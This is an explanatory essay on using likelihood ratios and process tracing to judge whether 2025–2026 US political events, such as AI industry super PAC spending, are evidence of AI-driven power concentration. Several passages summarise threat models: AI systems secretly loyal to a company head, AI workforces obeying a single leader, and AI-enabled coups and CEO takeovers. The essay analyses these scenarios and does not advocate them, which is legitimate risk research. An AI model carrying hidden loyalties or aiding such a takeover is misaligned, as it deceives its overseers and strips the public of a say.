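# How far political events should move estimates of AI power-concentration risk when ordinary politics predicts them too

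## How a likelihood ratio turns an event into an update

AI power concentration is the possibility that artificial intelligence will let a small group make decisions that many people and institutions now share. In its extreme form (X), that group makes nearly all important decisions and most people have no say. Some observers saw early steps toward this in American politics in 2025 and 2026. AI money went into elections, the federal government moved against state AI laws and took stakes in chip companies, and the Pentagon excluded the AI developer Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

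Rich industries lobbied, presidents reached for more power and governments backed favoured companies long before AI. When they do these things now, there are at least two candidate explanations. The concentration hypothesis (C) is that mechanisms specific to AI are already giving a small group political power it could not have gained by ordinary means. The ordinary-politics hypothesis (O) is that lobbying, executive power-seeking and industrial policy account for what happened. Probability theory provides a short calculation for how far an event should move someone from O towards C, but it is hard to choose the numbers that go into it.

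### Prior, ratio, posterior

A probability here is a number between 0 and 1, or a percentage, for how strongly it is reasonable to believe a claim given the available information. Odds express the same belief as the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of its rival. If exactly one of two hypotheses is true and the first has a probability of 30%, the second has a probability of 70%, and the odds on the first are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, in this case 0.43 / 1.43, or about 0.30.

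The prior is what someone believes before taking an event into account, and the posterior is what they should believe afterwards. The likelihood ratio connects the two. It is the probability of the event if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Bayes' rule, in what textbooks call its odds form, is then a single multiplication:

> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

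In symbols, with H for the hypothesis, R for the rival, E for the event, and P(E | H) for the probability of E if H is true:

> P(H | E) / P(R | E) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | R)]

To see why this works, suppose H is true in 30 of 100 possible worlds and R is true in the other 70. The event happens in 60% of the H worlds and 30% of the R worlds, a likelihood ratio of 2, so it happens in 18 H worlds and 21 R worlds. Someone who learns that the event happened knows they are in one of those 39 worlds, 18 of which (46%) are H worlds. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.43 × 2 is 0.86 and 0.86 / 1.86 is 46%.

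With the same 30% prior, a ratio of 1.2 gives a posterior of 34%, which most people would struggle to distinguish from 30%. A ratio of 10 gives 81%. Ratios below 1 count against the hypothesis, so a ratio of one half lowers 30% to 18%. A ratio of exactly 1 leaves the prior unchanged, however dramatic the event.

### Why an event that fits may show nothing

An event that is equally likely under two hypotheses has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is not evidence for either over the other. People often defend a reading of the news by pointing out that their hypothesis would lead one to expect the event, but this supports only a claim about P(E | H), the numerator of the ratio. Suppose someone thinks that AI companies are capturing the state, and then learns that the companies have hired more lobbyists. The hiring is very likely if that hypothesis is true, but about as likely if AI is merely a newly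 rich industry facing regulation, since such industries hire lobbyists. Such an event lacks diagnosticity, the power to tell two hypotheses apart.

By the same logic, an event can be strong evidence for H even if it was unlikely under H. An event with a 5% chance under H and a 0.1% chance under R favours H by 50 to 1.

The ratio also depends on the rival hypothesis. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, illustrate this with a murder case in which detectives find suspect A's glove at the scene. If the only other suspect is a stranger to A, the glove counts heavily against A, because a stranger would be unlikely to have it. If the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have taken the glove and planted it, the glove counts for much less. Fairfield and Charman conclude that nobody should compare a hypothesis with its bare negation. "A did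 not do it" covers very different explanations, and the probability of finding the glove is undefined until someone specifies which ones.

In politics, "AI is not concentrating power" is also a bundle of hypotheses. A careless analyst can make almost any event look like strong evidence for C by comparing C with a weak rival, such as a world in which companies never seek favours and presidents respect every limit on their office.

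### Putting evidence on a scale

Multiplying ratios is awkward to do in the head, and adding is easier, so statisticians often take logarithms. The British statistician I. J. Good, who learned the approach from Alan Turing during their wartime codebreaking, gave the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the name "weight of evidence", and later surveyed its history and uses in *Weight of Evidence*. Turing's unit for it was the ban, which divides into ten decibans by analogy with the decibel. Fairfield and Charman simply write decibels:

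> weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀ (likelihood ratio)

A likelihood ratio of 10 has a weight of 10 decibels, a ratio of 100 has a weight of 20, and a ratio of 1 has a weight of zero. Evidence against the hypothesis has a negative weight. With odds also in decibels, Bayes' rule becomes addition. The updated odds are the prior odds plus the weight of each new piece of evidence, though events that share a cause need special handling. I. J. Good thought that one decibel, roughly the step from even odds to odds of 5 to 4, was about the smallest difference in belief that a person could reliably judge. A ratio of 1.2 is slightly less than one decibel.

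*Bayes Factors* (Kass and Raftery, 1995) provides a widely used scale for describing the strength of evidence in words. A Bayes factor is the same as a likelihood ratio, at least when each hypothesis gives the event one definite probability. The scale classes a ratio between 1 and 3 as not worth more than a bare mention, one between 3 and 20 as positive evidence, one between 20 and 150 as strong, and anything higher as very strong. The table shows these labels alongside the decibels and the resulting posteriors for priors of 30% and 5%.

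| Likelihood ratio | Weight (decibels) | Kass and Raftery's label | Posterior from 30% | Posterior from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.8 | bare mention | 34% | 6% |
| 2 | 3 | bare mention | 46% | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | positive | 81% | 34% |
| 100 | 20 | strong | 98% | 84% |

Two people can agree on an event's likelihood ratio and still reach very different estimates, because they started with very different priors. This is why Fairfield and Charman list reporting only the ratio, and letting readers supply their own priors, as one of the reasonable approaches.

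The verbal labels need some care because they grew out of work on when to accept a scientific theory, where a high bar makes sense. A likelihood ratio of 2 would not settle a scientific question, but it raises a 30% belief to about 46%, and that difference might reasonably matter to someone deciding how much to spend on guarding against a danger. "Not worth more than a bare mention" describes the evidence from one event, and several such events can add up if they really are separate.

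### Van Evera's four tests

Political scientists had terms for strong and weak evidence before many of them wrote down probabilities. Stephen Van Evera's 1997 *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* set out these terms as four kinds of test of a hypothesis. Each kind can be described by two probabilities, the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true and the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false.

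One hypothesis is that a minister sold a road contract for a bribe, and the rival is that the winning firm made the best offer. A hoop test checks for something that would almost certainly be true if he sold the contract, such as his having had a say in the award. Finding that he had no say would nearly clear him, but finding that he had one proves little, because ministers often have a say in honest awards too. A smoking gun is evidence that almost never accompanies an honest award, such as a bank transfer from the firm to the minister's brother. The transfer would be damning, but its absence means little because people who take bribes usually hide them more carefully.

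A clue is doubly decisive when it is nearly certain under one hypothesis and nearly impossible under the other. If the police had recorded all the minister's conversations throughout the bidding, the tapes would more or less settle whether there was a bribe, whether or not he named his price on them. A straw in the wind is a clue too weak to settle the question. For example, the minister and the head of the firm had dinner together while the bids were open, which is perhaps a little more common when there is a bribe to arrange.

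The probabilities below are illustrative, and the last two columns assume a 30% prior that the minister took the bribe.

| Test | Clue | Probability if bribed | Probability if not | Posterior if found | Posterior if absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | Minister had a say | 0.95 | 0.50 | 45% | 4% |
| Smoking gun | Transfer to his brother | 0.20 | 0.01 | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | Names a price on full recordings | 0.95 | 0.01 | 98% | 2% |
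| Straw in the wind | Dinner during the bidding | 0.60 | 0.40 | 39% | 22% |

The last column is easy to forget. If finding a clue would raise the probability of a hypothesis, then searching properly and not finding the clue must lower it, even if only slightly. An analyst makes an arithmetical mistake if they would have counted the dinner as suspicious but treat its absence as a sign of how careful the minister was.

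Fairfield and Charman would drop the four labels. They argue that evidence differs in degree, and that named tests tempt people to announce that a hypothesis has "passed" instead of asking by how much. They cite Andrew Bennett, one of the political scientists who brought Bayes into the field, who had illustrated a smoking gun with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05. That is a ratio of 4, or 6 decibels, which takes a 30% prior to only 63%, weaker evidence than "smoking gun" suggests. The labels are still a useful shorthand for which of the two probabilities makes the ratio large or small, so long as a number follows.

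### Bayes applied to a single case

Process tracing tests rival explanations of a single historical case against detailed evidence of how it unfolded. To do this with explicit probabilities, Fairfield and Charman start by listing specific, mutually exclusive hypotheses. Where two causes may both have operated, they suggest writing a separate hypothesis for each balance between them, such as "mostly the first" and "both about equally". For each hypothesis, the analyst then asks how surprising the evidence would be if that hypothesis were true.

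Their worked case is a 2005 Chilean reform that abolished a tax subsidy benefiting the rich. Fairfield argues that the right-wing opposition gave way because the president had publicly tied the subsidy to inequality during an election campaign, after the opposition's candidate had himself complained about inequality. One rival explanation is Chile's consensual party institutions. Another is that the opposition's wealthy supporters had less reason to fight because they had fewer eligible assets by then.

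Informants in the governing coalition told Fairfield that the coalition had considered abolishing the subsidy in several earlier reforms and had dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. She and Charman gave this testimony 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, against the institutional explanation, since the same institutions had been in place all along and had produced no consensus. They gave the same testimony only 3 decibels, a ratio of 2, against the shrinking-assets explanation, because assets might have fallen far enough in 2005 or just as easily in some other year.

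A second piece of evidence came from interviews in which a finance ministry official and the former president both said that the inequality argument had forced the opposition to act. Fairfield and Charman weigh the fact that the two men said this, rather than assuming it was true, because politicians have reason to tell a flattering story either way. Because they trusted these informants, they settled on 10 decibels against each rival hypothesis. They counted the two interviews as one item because the two men would have shared their views with each other. The same distinction between a statement and its truth applies to a company's press release or a president's account of his own motives.

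### The objection that the numbers are invented

Nobody measured the 1,000 or the 2, and Fairfield and Charman concede that assigning such values involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness" and may only hide the vagueness of ordinary words behind false precision. They add that people need more than a day or two of intensive training to become good at the method, and that their reasoning may get worse before it gets better. When the evidence is mixed, small changes in the inputs can reverse the result.

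Zaks (2020), in *Updating Bayesian(s)*, reaches a harsher verdict. She examines the main claims that advocates make for the method, including that it guards against confirmation bias and after-the-fact theorising, and judges that in its current state it introduces more bias than it removes. An analyst could introduce bias by generously giving each of four clues a likelihood ratio of 4. No single clue would persuade a sceptic, but the ratios multiply to 256, which raises a 30% prior to 99%. The analyst may never have felt that sure, because the figure comes from four guesses and an assumption that the clues are independent.

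Analysts often try to fix this by giving a range instead of a single figure. Fairfield and Charman doubt that this helps much, since the ends of the range are as arbitrary as the single figure was. They are right that a range doesn't solve the problem, but it does make the problem visible. Suppose an analyst thinks an event had a probability between 0.5 and 0.7 under H and between 0.3 and 0.5 under R. Even these modest-sounding ranges allow a likelihood ratio anywhere from 1 to 2.3. With a prior of 30%, the posterior then runs from 30% to 50%, so readers can see that the event might not be evidence for either hypothesis.

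The better defence of stating a likelihood ratio is that people make the judgement anyway. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports Macartan Humphreys's remark that scholars already had to make judgements to draw conclusions from cases, and that Bayesian analysis makes those judgements more transparent and reliable. A commentator who writes that some event "shows" that power is slipping away from the public has assigned a high likelihood ratio without saying so, which leaves readers no explicit estimate to dispute.

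Once an analyst writes down the two probabilities and the reasons for them, a critic can dispute either one. Suppose the analyst put the event at 0.6 under H and 0.3 under R, for a posterior of 46%. The critic accepts the 0.6 but points out that other industries of similar size did the same thing about half the time, so the second figure should be 0.5. The ratio drops from 2 to 1.2, and the posterior falls to 34%. They now disagree about how often industries of that size do this, which they can check by counting cases.

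## The two hypotheses and what each predicts

To estimate how probable an event is under C and under O, an analyst needs to know fairly exactly what each hypothesis claims. C is harder to specify because it is a claim about the present, while the people who worry most about AI and political power have mostly written about the future. O draws on an older literature about lobbies and presidents, most of which is not about AI.

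### The concentration hypothesis

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could weaken that dependence.

One risk is an AI workforce loyal to a single leader. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with systems that obey him, without any open plan to seize power. In one of the report's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robot soldiers as tensions with a rival rise. It trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which should come first when the two conflict.

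Another is secret loyalty, where the head of an AI company could have its systems trained to serve him while they appeared to serve everyone. Those systems would help build the next generation and could pass the loyalty on, eventually to systems that run military equipment. The last is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking or political strategy that their opponents could not match.

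A plotter could seize power with only part of the army. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes how 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967. Small coups like this work when the rest of the army believes that the plotters have already won. Davidson made a similar point about military AI systems in August 2025 on the AI safety podcast AXRP (*Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*). He thought that if a tenth of a country's systems were secretly loyal to one person and the rest did nothing in a crisis, that tenth would be enough for a coup.

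The 80,000 Hours profile adds two routes that need no coup. One is economic. Governments have reason to look after their citizens because healthy, contented people work harder, pay more tax and rarely rebel. If AI did most of the work and AI companies paid most of the tax, a government would have less to lose by ignoring everyone else. Hadshar has compared this with states that depend on oil revenue. By her rough figures, oil provides about 30% of public revenue in Norway, 70% in the Gulf states and 90% in Equatorial Guinea. Norway has stayed democratic, perhaps because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived, or perhaps because 30% is too small a share to undermine democracy.

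In the epistemic route, people might become unable to see that they are losing power, or to organise against it. AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them, and a company with better AI than anyone else could run a separate persuasion campaign for each member of Congress. Hadshar regards this as the least studied of the routes.

All of this leads towards X. The profile defines extreme concentration as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future, which is close to X. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, also require that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse the arrangement. X leaves that condition out, so it is at least as probable as the outcome they define. It includes, for example, a case where a small group takes nearly all power and loses it ten years later.

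C is a much more modest and more immediate claim than any of these scenarios, since it concerns power that a small group already has. The Forethought report states that all three of its risk factors depend on AI far more capable than the systems of April 2025, and it does not claim that AI has given anyone such power yet. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, recorded in December 2025, Hadshar said that if AI never improved beyond its current level, she would expect only moderate concentration, within the historical range.

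So someone can consider X a pressing danger and still give C a low probability. But both judgements concern the AI of 2025 and will become outdated as the systems improve. A weak form of exclusive access has existed for some time, since AI companies use some models internally without releasing them, and Anthropic withheld its Mythos model. For C to be true, the people with access must also have used it to gain political power.

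### The ordinary-politics hypothesis

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake tend to beat large groups with a little at stake. Suppose a rule is worth $1 billion to five companies and costs the American public the same amount. Each company stands to gain $200 million and will happily pay for lobbyists. Each American loses about $3 and would benefit from other people's protests without joining them. The companies can get their rule without anyone having unusual power or bad intentions.

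George Stigler went further in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. An industry may want subsidies, or rules that keep competitors out. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airline to start up since the board's creation in 1938. On this view, it is no surprise when a large AI company opposes one regulation and supports another that would burden smaller rivals.

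An industry also has to deal with whoever holds office. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, AI companies spent 2023 insisting that they favoured regulation, then changed their message as political power shifted. O predicts this, because lobbyists ask for what they think they can get. The companies would have less reason to adjust if AI had already made them stronger than the politicians.

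Executive power-seeking needs a separate explanation, since presidents don't seek power on behalf of an industry. In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo described executive aggrandisement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, often by legal means, as in Turkey and Ecuador. In a Carnegie Endowment paper, researchers compared backsliding countries and concluded that leaders are central to the explanation, while inequality, slow growth and polarisation make backsliding easier but don't usually drive it.

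Backsliding is also common. The University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches western democracies* reports that researchers at the V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, found it in nearly a quarter of countries in 2025. Most of those countries have no leading AI company. The researchers also called the speed of the American decline unprecedented, but speed is evidence for C only if AI helps to explain it, and a determined president with a compliant legislature could also move fast.

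The last part of the ordinary-politics hypothesis is industrial policy, the use of public money and power to favour particular industries. Governments support industries they think matter for defence, jobs or competition with a rival country. In 1987, for example, the US government began paying part of the costs of Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers, because it feared dependence on Japan. A government that believes AI will decide its contest with China has a stronger version of the same motive, whether or not the belief is correct.

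*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a broader reason to expect ordinary explanations to hold up. It compares AI to electricity and other general-purpose technologies, which took decades to change how people worked because organisations had to restructure around them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI companies will have plenty of money long before their products can replace an army or a civil service. That makes C less likely at any given date. Concentration of power could still happen and do harm, and they include it among the risks of a normal technology.

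### Rival accounts of the present

X is possible under O as well as under C, so O should not be treated as the safe hypothesis. Davidson described how an elected leader turned Venezuela from a long-standing democracy into an authoritarian state by gradually removing checks on his power, with no help from AI. A president could do the same in another country, and his successor could then fill the courts, ministries and barracks with loyal AI systems. O would correctly explain the first stage, but X would still be the result. Hadshar made the related point that a country's ability to resist an AI-enabled power grab depends on whether its institutions are already compromised, whatever compromised them.

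For this reason, C and O have to be rival accounts of the causes at work now, and both must leave the future open. C is true if AI-specific mechanisms already give a small group enough extra power to win political outcomes it would otherwise have lost, though ordinary causes such as lobbying and presidential ambition may also be operating. O is true if those ordinary causes are enough to explain the outcomes. Under these definitions, exactly one of them is true.

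A useful test is to replace AI with another industry of similar wealth and prominence. If the event would have been about as likely with oil or pharmaceutical companies, it is only weak evidence for C. On 12 June 2026, the US government issued an export-control directive that cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive narrowed access to powerful AI, as someone who believed C might expect. But in the 1990s the government also restricted exports of strong encryption software, because it thought foreigners might use the software against American interests. This precedent suggests that the government would have been about as likely to restrict a different technology that raised similar concerns, so the directive is only weak evidence for C.

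It is better to count the money that companies and investors made from AI as ordinary if it buys what other money buys. One could argue that anything they buy with it is an effect of AI, but that would make C true almost by definition. By the same reasoning, every donation from an oil company would be an "oil-specific mechanism". AI money would stop being ordinary if, say, the government came to depend on AI companies for most of its revenue, or if the companies could spend it on AI systems that did political work no number of hired people could do.

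O still covers several causes, so Fairfield and Charman's warning about vague rival hypotheses applies to it. An analyst should name the specific ordinary cause for each event. Lobbying, for example, explains a campaign donation very well but a president's quarrel with a company rather badly.

### Published estimates

Few people have published a probability for anything like X. In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, with no end date, and called the figure "very made up". He thought some of the necessary steps were fairly likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superintelligent AI. He thought others were less likely than not, such as an executive deciding to do something truly egregious and the plan working. He suggested two steps at 40% each, which multiply to 16%, and treated 10% as in the right range. He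 then wondered whether the answer should be higher, since either a company or a president might make the attempt.

A second estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, published in October 2025, Alex Kastner reports that the team's guesses of the probability that a company's chief executive will use AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI systems do not take over for themselves. Including takeovers by groups of conspirators would raise the probability. Kastner's scenario illustrates how a takeover might happen and makes several assumptions that could easily be false, including that developers can give AI the goals they intend but nobody else can reliably check those goals.

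The third figure concerns a less extreme outcome, in which more of the world's ten largest economies become authoritarian. The Economist Intelligence Unit's annual democracy index classes two of them, China and Russia, as authoritarian. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel of AI experts answered questions about these countries between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The median expert expected the number of authoritarian countries to stay roughly the same through 2040, but gave a probability of about 25% that at least two of the other eight will have become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress by 2030 is rapid. "Rapid" here means AI that can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Experts who expected more backsliding argued that such AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression.

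None of these numbers is an estimate of P(X). A coup in one country, even the United States, would leave other governments in place. The 80,000 Hours profile stresses how long the path might be from controlling one institution to making all the important decisions. A country can become authoritarian while thousands of officials, generals and business owners still have a say. The profile calls the probability of extreme concentration high enough to be very concerning but gives no figure.

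Political events play a small part in the reasoning behind these estimates. Davidson mentioned that Elon Musk had altered the instructions behind Grok, his company's chatbot, to promote political views Musk liked. Davidson used this to support the claim that company leaders will want to use AI to gain influence. Stead and Hobbs call the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon "a warning shot" for future risks, but don't give a probability. Nobody in this group reports changing a numerical estimate after a political event.

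The sources are also not fully independent of one another. Hadshar co-wrote the Forethought report and wrote the 80,000 Hours profile. Kastner drew heavily on the Forethought report and thanked all three of its authors for feedback, and Stead and Hobbs thanked Hadshar. Much of these writers' agreement that the risk is serious therefore comes from one line of argument. The expert panel is more independent, although it answered a different question.

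### From present causes to the future outcome

An event that favours C over O does not raise the probability of X by the same amount, because X might fail to happen under C and might happen under O. The calculation takes two steps. The likelihood ratio first updates the odds on C, and the law of total probability then carries the result over to X:

> P(X) = P(X | C) × P(C) + P(X | O) × P(O)

Suppose, for illustration, that P(C) is 30%, P(X | C) is 20% and P(X | O) is 5%. A P(C) below one half fits Forethought's view that the mechanisms need much more capable AI, and 30% allows for AI's progress since Forethought wrote. P(X | C) should be well above P(X | O), because institutions that are already giving way to weak versions of the mechanisms would probably do worse against strong ones. It should also be well below 100%, because AI capabilities may level off, governments may respond, and would-be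 dictators may hesitate to rely on systems that could turn on them. P(X | O) is above zero because ordinary politics can prepare the way for X and AI may become far more capable later.

With these values, C contributes 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 percentage points, and O contributes 0.05 × 0.70, or 3.5 points, so P(X) is 9.5%. Suppose an event then occurs that is twice as likely under C as under O. The probability of C rises from 30% to about 46%, and that of O falls to 54%. C now contributes 9.2 points and O contributes 2.7, so P(X) rises to 11.9%.

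The belief about present causes moved by 16 percentage points, and the belief about the outcome moved by 2.4. The general rule follows from the formula:

> change in P(X) = [P(X | C) − P(X | O)] × change in P(C)

The gap between the two conditional probabilities is 15 percentage points here, so P(X) changes by 15% of any change in P(C). An event with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise P(C) to 81% but P(X) only to about 17%. Even certainty that C is true would raise P(X) only to 20%.

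Other people could reasonably start with different estimates. Someone who puts P(C) at 10% and P(X | C) at 10%, and keeps P(X | O) at 5%, would raise P(X) from 5.5% to 5.9% after the same event. Someone who instead puts P(C) at 50% and P(X | C) at 40% would raise it from 22.5% to 28.3%, and so should take the news much more seriously.

### What an event reveals and what it changes

A creaking board can reveal that a floor is rotten. Sawing through one of the beams makes the floor weaker whether or not it was rotten to begin with. Political events can do either of these things, and the calculation so far has covered only the first. It assumed that 20% and 5% stayed fixed while the event shifted belief between C and O. With an event E that also alters the world, the formula becomes:

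> P(X | E) = P(X | C, E) × P(C | E) + P(X | O, E) × P(O | E)

An analyst can use the likelihood ratio to update P(C) to P(C | E), but updating P(X | O) to P(X | O, E) requires a separate judgement about what the event makes easier or harder.

Suppose a court rules that a president may dismiss the members of an independent commission at will. Presidents have long wanted this kind of power, so the ruling might be equally likely under C and under O. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and P(C) would stay at 30%. But a later president could use the precedent to remove officials who objected to a dangerous use of AI. If this raised P(X | O) from 5% to 8% and left P(X | C) unchanged, P(X) would rise from 9.5% to 11.6%, almost as high as after the event with a likelihood ratio of 2. The increase would be larger if the precedent also made X easier under C.

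How much such an event should change someone's estimate also depends on how strongly they expected it. The 5% was already an average over futures with and without the ruling. Suppose P(X | O) would be 2% without the ruling. If the ruling had a 50% chance, P(X | O) with it must be 8%, because the two average to 5%. If the ruling had a 90% chance, P(X | O) with it would be only about 5.3%, so the announcement should barely change the estimate. People who confidently predicted a precedent and then sharply raised their estimate when it arrived have counted it twice.

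These changes can make X more or less likely. The 80,000 Hours profile describes power grabs, wealth and control of information as reinforcing each other, so that an early success in one makes the others easier. But most people, including most powerful people, stand to lose from extreme concentration, and a visible abuse might act as a "warning shot" that leads legislators to restrict the next one. An event could then be evidence for C and still leave X less likely than before.

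The two effects are easy to confuse because people use the same vocabulary for both. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* guessed, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation by a secretly loyal AI could shift the odds of the CEO becoming dictator by a Bayes factor of at most 10. A Bayes factor usually measures how far an observation should shift belief, but the commenter was estimating how much the manipulation would help the CEO, which is a causal claim.

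### Observations that could separate C from O

The table gives examples of what each hypothesis predicts. "Unlikely" does not mean impossible, and C permits most of what O predicts, so the last three observations count only moderately against C. The observations that favour C would be much stronger evidence, but several would be hard to detect. A company that had given its AI a secret loyalty would try to hide it, so failing to find one lowers the probability of C only slightly, unless independent auditors with full access have looked.

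| Observation | If C is true | If O is true | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies spend heavily on lobbying and elections | Likely | Likely | Rich industries that face regulation do this |
| A president rewards or punishes particular AI companies | Likely | Likely | Leaders who want more power use their leverage over business |
| The government subsidises chip companies or buys their shares | Likely | Likely | Governments support industries they consider strategic |
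| An agency's AI systems carry out orders that its staff had refused | Fairly likely | Unlikely | AI has removed the need for human cooperation |
| Auditors find that an AI system in government secretly favours its developer | Possible | Very unlikely | Ordinary lobbying does not work through hidden loyalties |
| A group with exclusive access to an AI system wins votes that money and lobbyists had failed to win | Fairly likely | Unlikely | The advantage comes from the AI and not from the group's wealth |
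| A president treats companies unconnected with AI in the same way | Possible | Likely | The cause is the president's ambition, whatever the industry |
| AI companies change their policies to suit each new government | Possible | Likely | The companies are following political power |
| AI companies lose political fights about as often as other rich industries | Unlikely | Likely | AI is giving them no extra power |

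## AI industry spending in the 2026 US elections

Heavy election spending is likely under both C and O, but an analyst could in good faith give AI spending on the scale of 2026 a 90% chance under O or only a 10% chance, depending on which earlier campaigns they compare it with. That choice largely determines whether the spending counts as evidence for C.

### The money and the results

Most of the AI industry's election money went through two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Leading the Future, founded in August 2025, campaigns for light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president,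 Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave another $25 million. By April 2026 the network claimed to have raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026).

Public First started a few months later as a counterweight and supports candidates who want stricter rules. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, on the condition that none of the money goes to elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money.

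The two networks fought hardest over one House seat. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state law that makes AI developers report safety incidents and publish their safeguards. When he ran in the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First spent $13 million to $15 million supporting him. He lost by about four points.

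The network that wanted Bores to lose spent much less than the network that wanted him to win, although his defeat looks like rich donors removing a critic and he blamed AI "oligarchs". The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. He had the support of the governor and the retiring congressman, and a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million on him, according to HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter that compiled other outlets' reporting on the race. Some observers thought the attacks had helped Bores by giving him an unpopular industry to run against.

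According to a Bloomberg count republished by NDTV Profit, at least 41 of the 48 congressional candidates backed by Leading the Future won in November, with two races still undecided. Public First's candidates won 10 of 17 races. The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", in a state Donald Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024.

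### Which total to use

Published totals for AI money differ by a factor of three, mainly because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave over $180 million to super PACs and non-profits. The recipients hadn't spent all of it, and Leading the Future still had more than $20 million after the election. Bloomberg reported that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million and Public First over $63 million, a total of at least $117 million, though the Public First figure came from the group itself.

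Counts of direct spending on federal candidates are lower. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from Federal Election Commission records that the two networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries. HR NEWS cites the same analysis for another $8.5 million on the general election, which brings the total to about $59 million by late October. Molly White's tracker, Tech Influence Watch, counted $79 million from all AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats by the end of the campaign.

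By 14 October, Leading the Future's main committee had received about $76 million and paid out $52 million, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028* (2026). But $47 million of those payments went to other committees, and the main committee reported no election spending of its own to the FEC. Adding its $52 million to what its affiliates spent on advertisements would count most of the money twice.

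Some of the remaining gap comes from spending outside federal races, such as the more than $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. A count limited to congressional races leaves that out. Public First's larger total probably includes work by its non-profit arm that the FEC doesn't treat as spending on a candidate. The $79 million figure is the most useful for comparisons with other industries because it comes from White's tracker, which also covers crypto.

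### What a win rate measures

Leading the Future's candidates won 85% of their races and Public First's won 59%. A donor can get a high win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway, so the gap may not mean that Leading the Future has more power over elections.

Suppose 38 of Leading the Future's 48 candidates were in safe seats and each had a 97% chance of winning without the network's help, while the other ten each had a 45% chance. They would win about 41 races on average (36.9 + 4.5), which is how many they did win. The actual mix of seats may have been different, but the example shows that 41 wins out of 48 is compatible with the spending having had no effect on who won.

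After the election, a spokesman for Fairshake, the crypto industry's main super PAC network, said that it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

Donors can still benefit from spending on safe seats. Where one party always wins in November, its primary decides who takes the seat, and Leading the Future spent $27.4 million on primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A politician who would have won without a donor's help may also take the donor's calls, but that doesn't guarantee agreement on policy. Byron Donalds, the Republican whom Leading the Future backed for governor of Florida, publicly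 supported state AI regulations that its funders opposed.

A better measure of the money's effect would compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the spending began. Even that would miss any politicians who kept quiet about AI for fear of becoming the next target.

### The reference-class problem

An analyst has to estimate the probability of the spending under O from comparable cases, and the estimate depends on which cases count as comparable. Similarly, a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons could be compared with smokers or with marathon runners, who have different death rates, and nothing about her determines which rate is hers.

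Philosophers used to treat this as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. In *The Reference Class Problem is Your Problem Too* (2007), Alan Hájek argued that it also affects the main rival accounts, at least in any version informative enough to guide what people believe. He thought that part of the problem goes away if all probabilities are conditional. The woman has one probability of dying given that she smokes and another given that she runs marathons, and she doesn't need a further one that is simply "hers". But he conceded that people still have to decide which of these probabilities to act on.

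The same applies to a likelihood ratio. P(E | O) is shorthand for P(E | O, K), where K is the background information about the industry. An analyst who picks a reference class is choosing which parts of K to use.

### Four ways to classify the same spending

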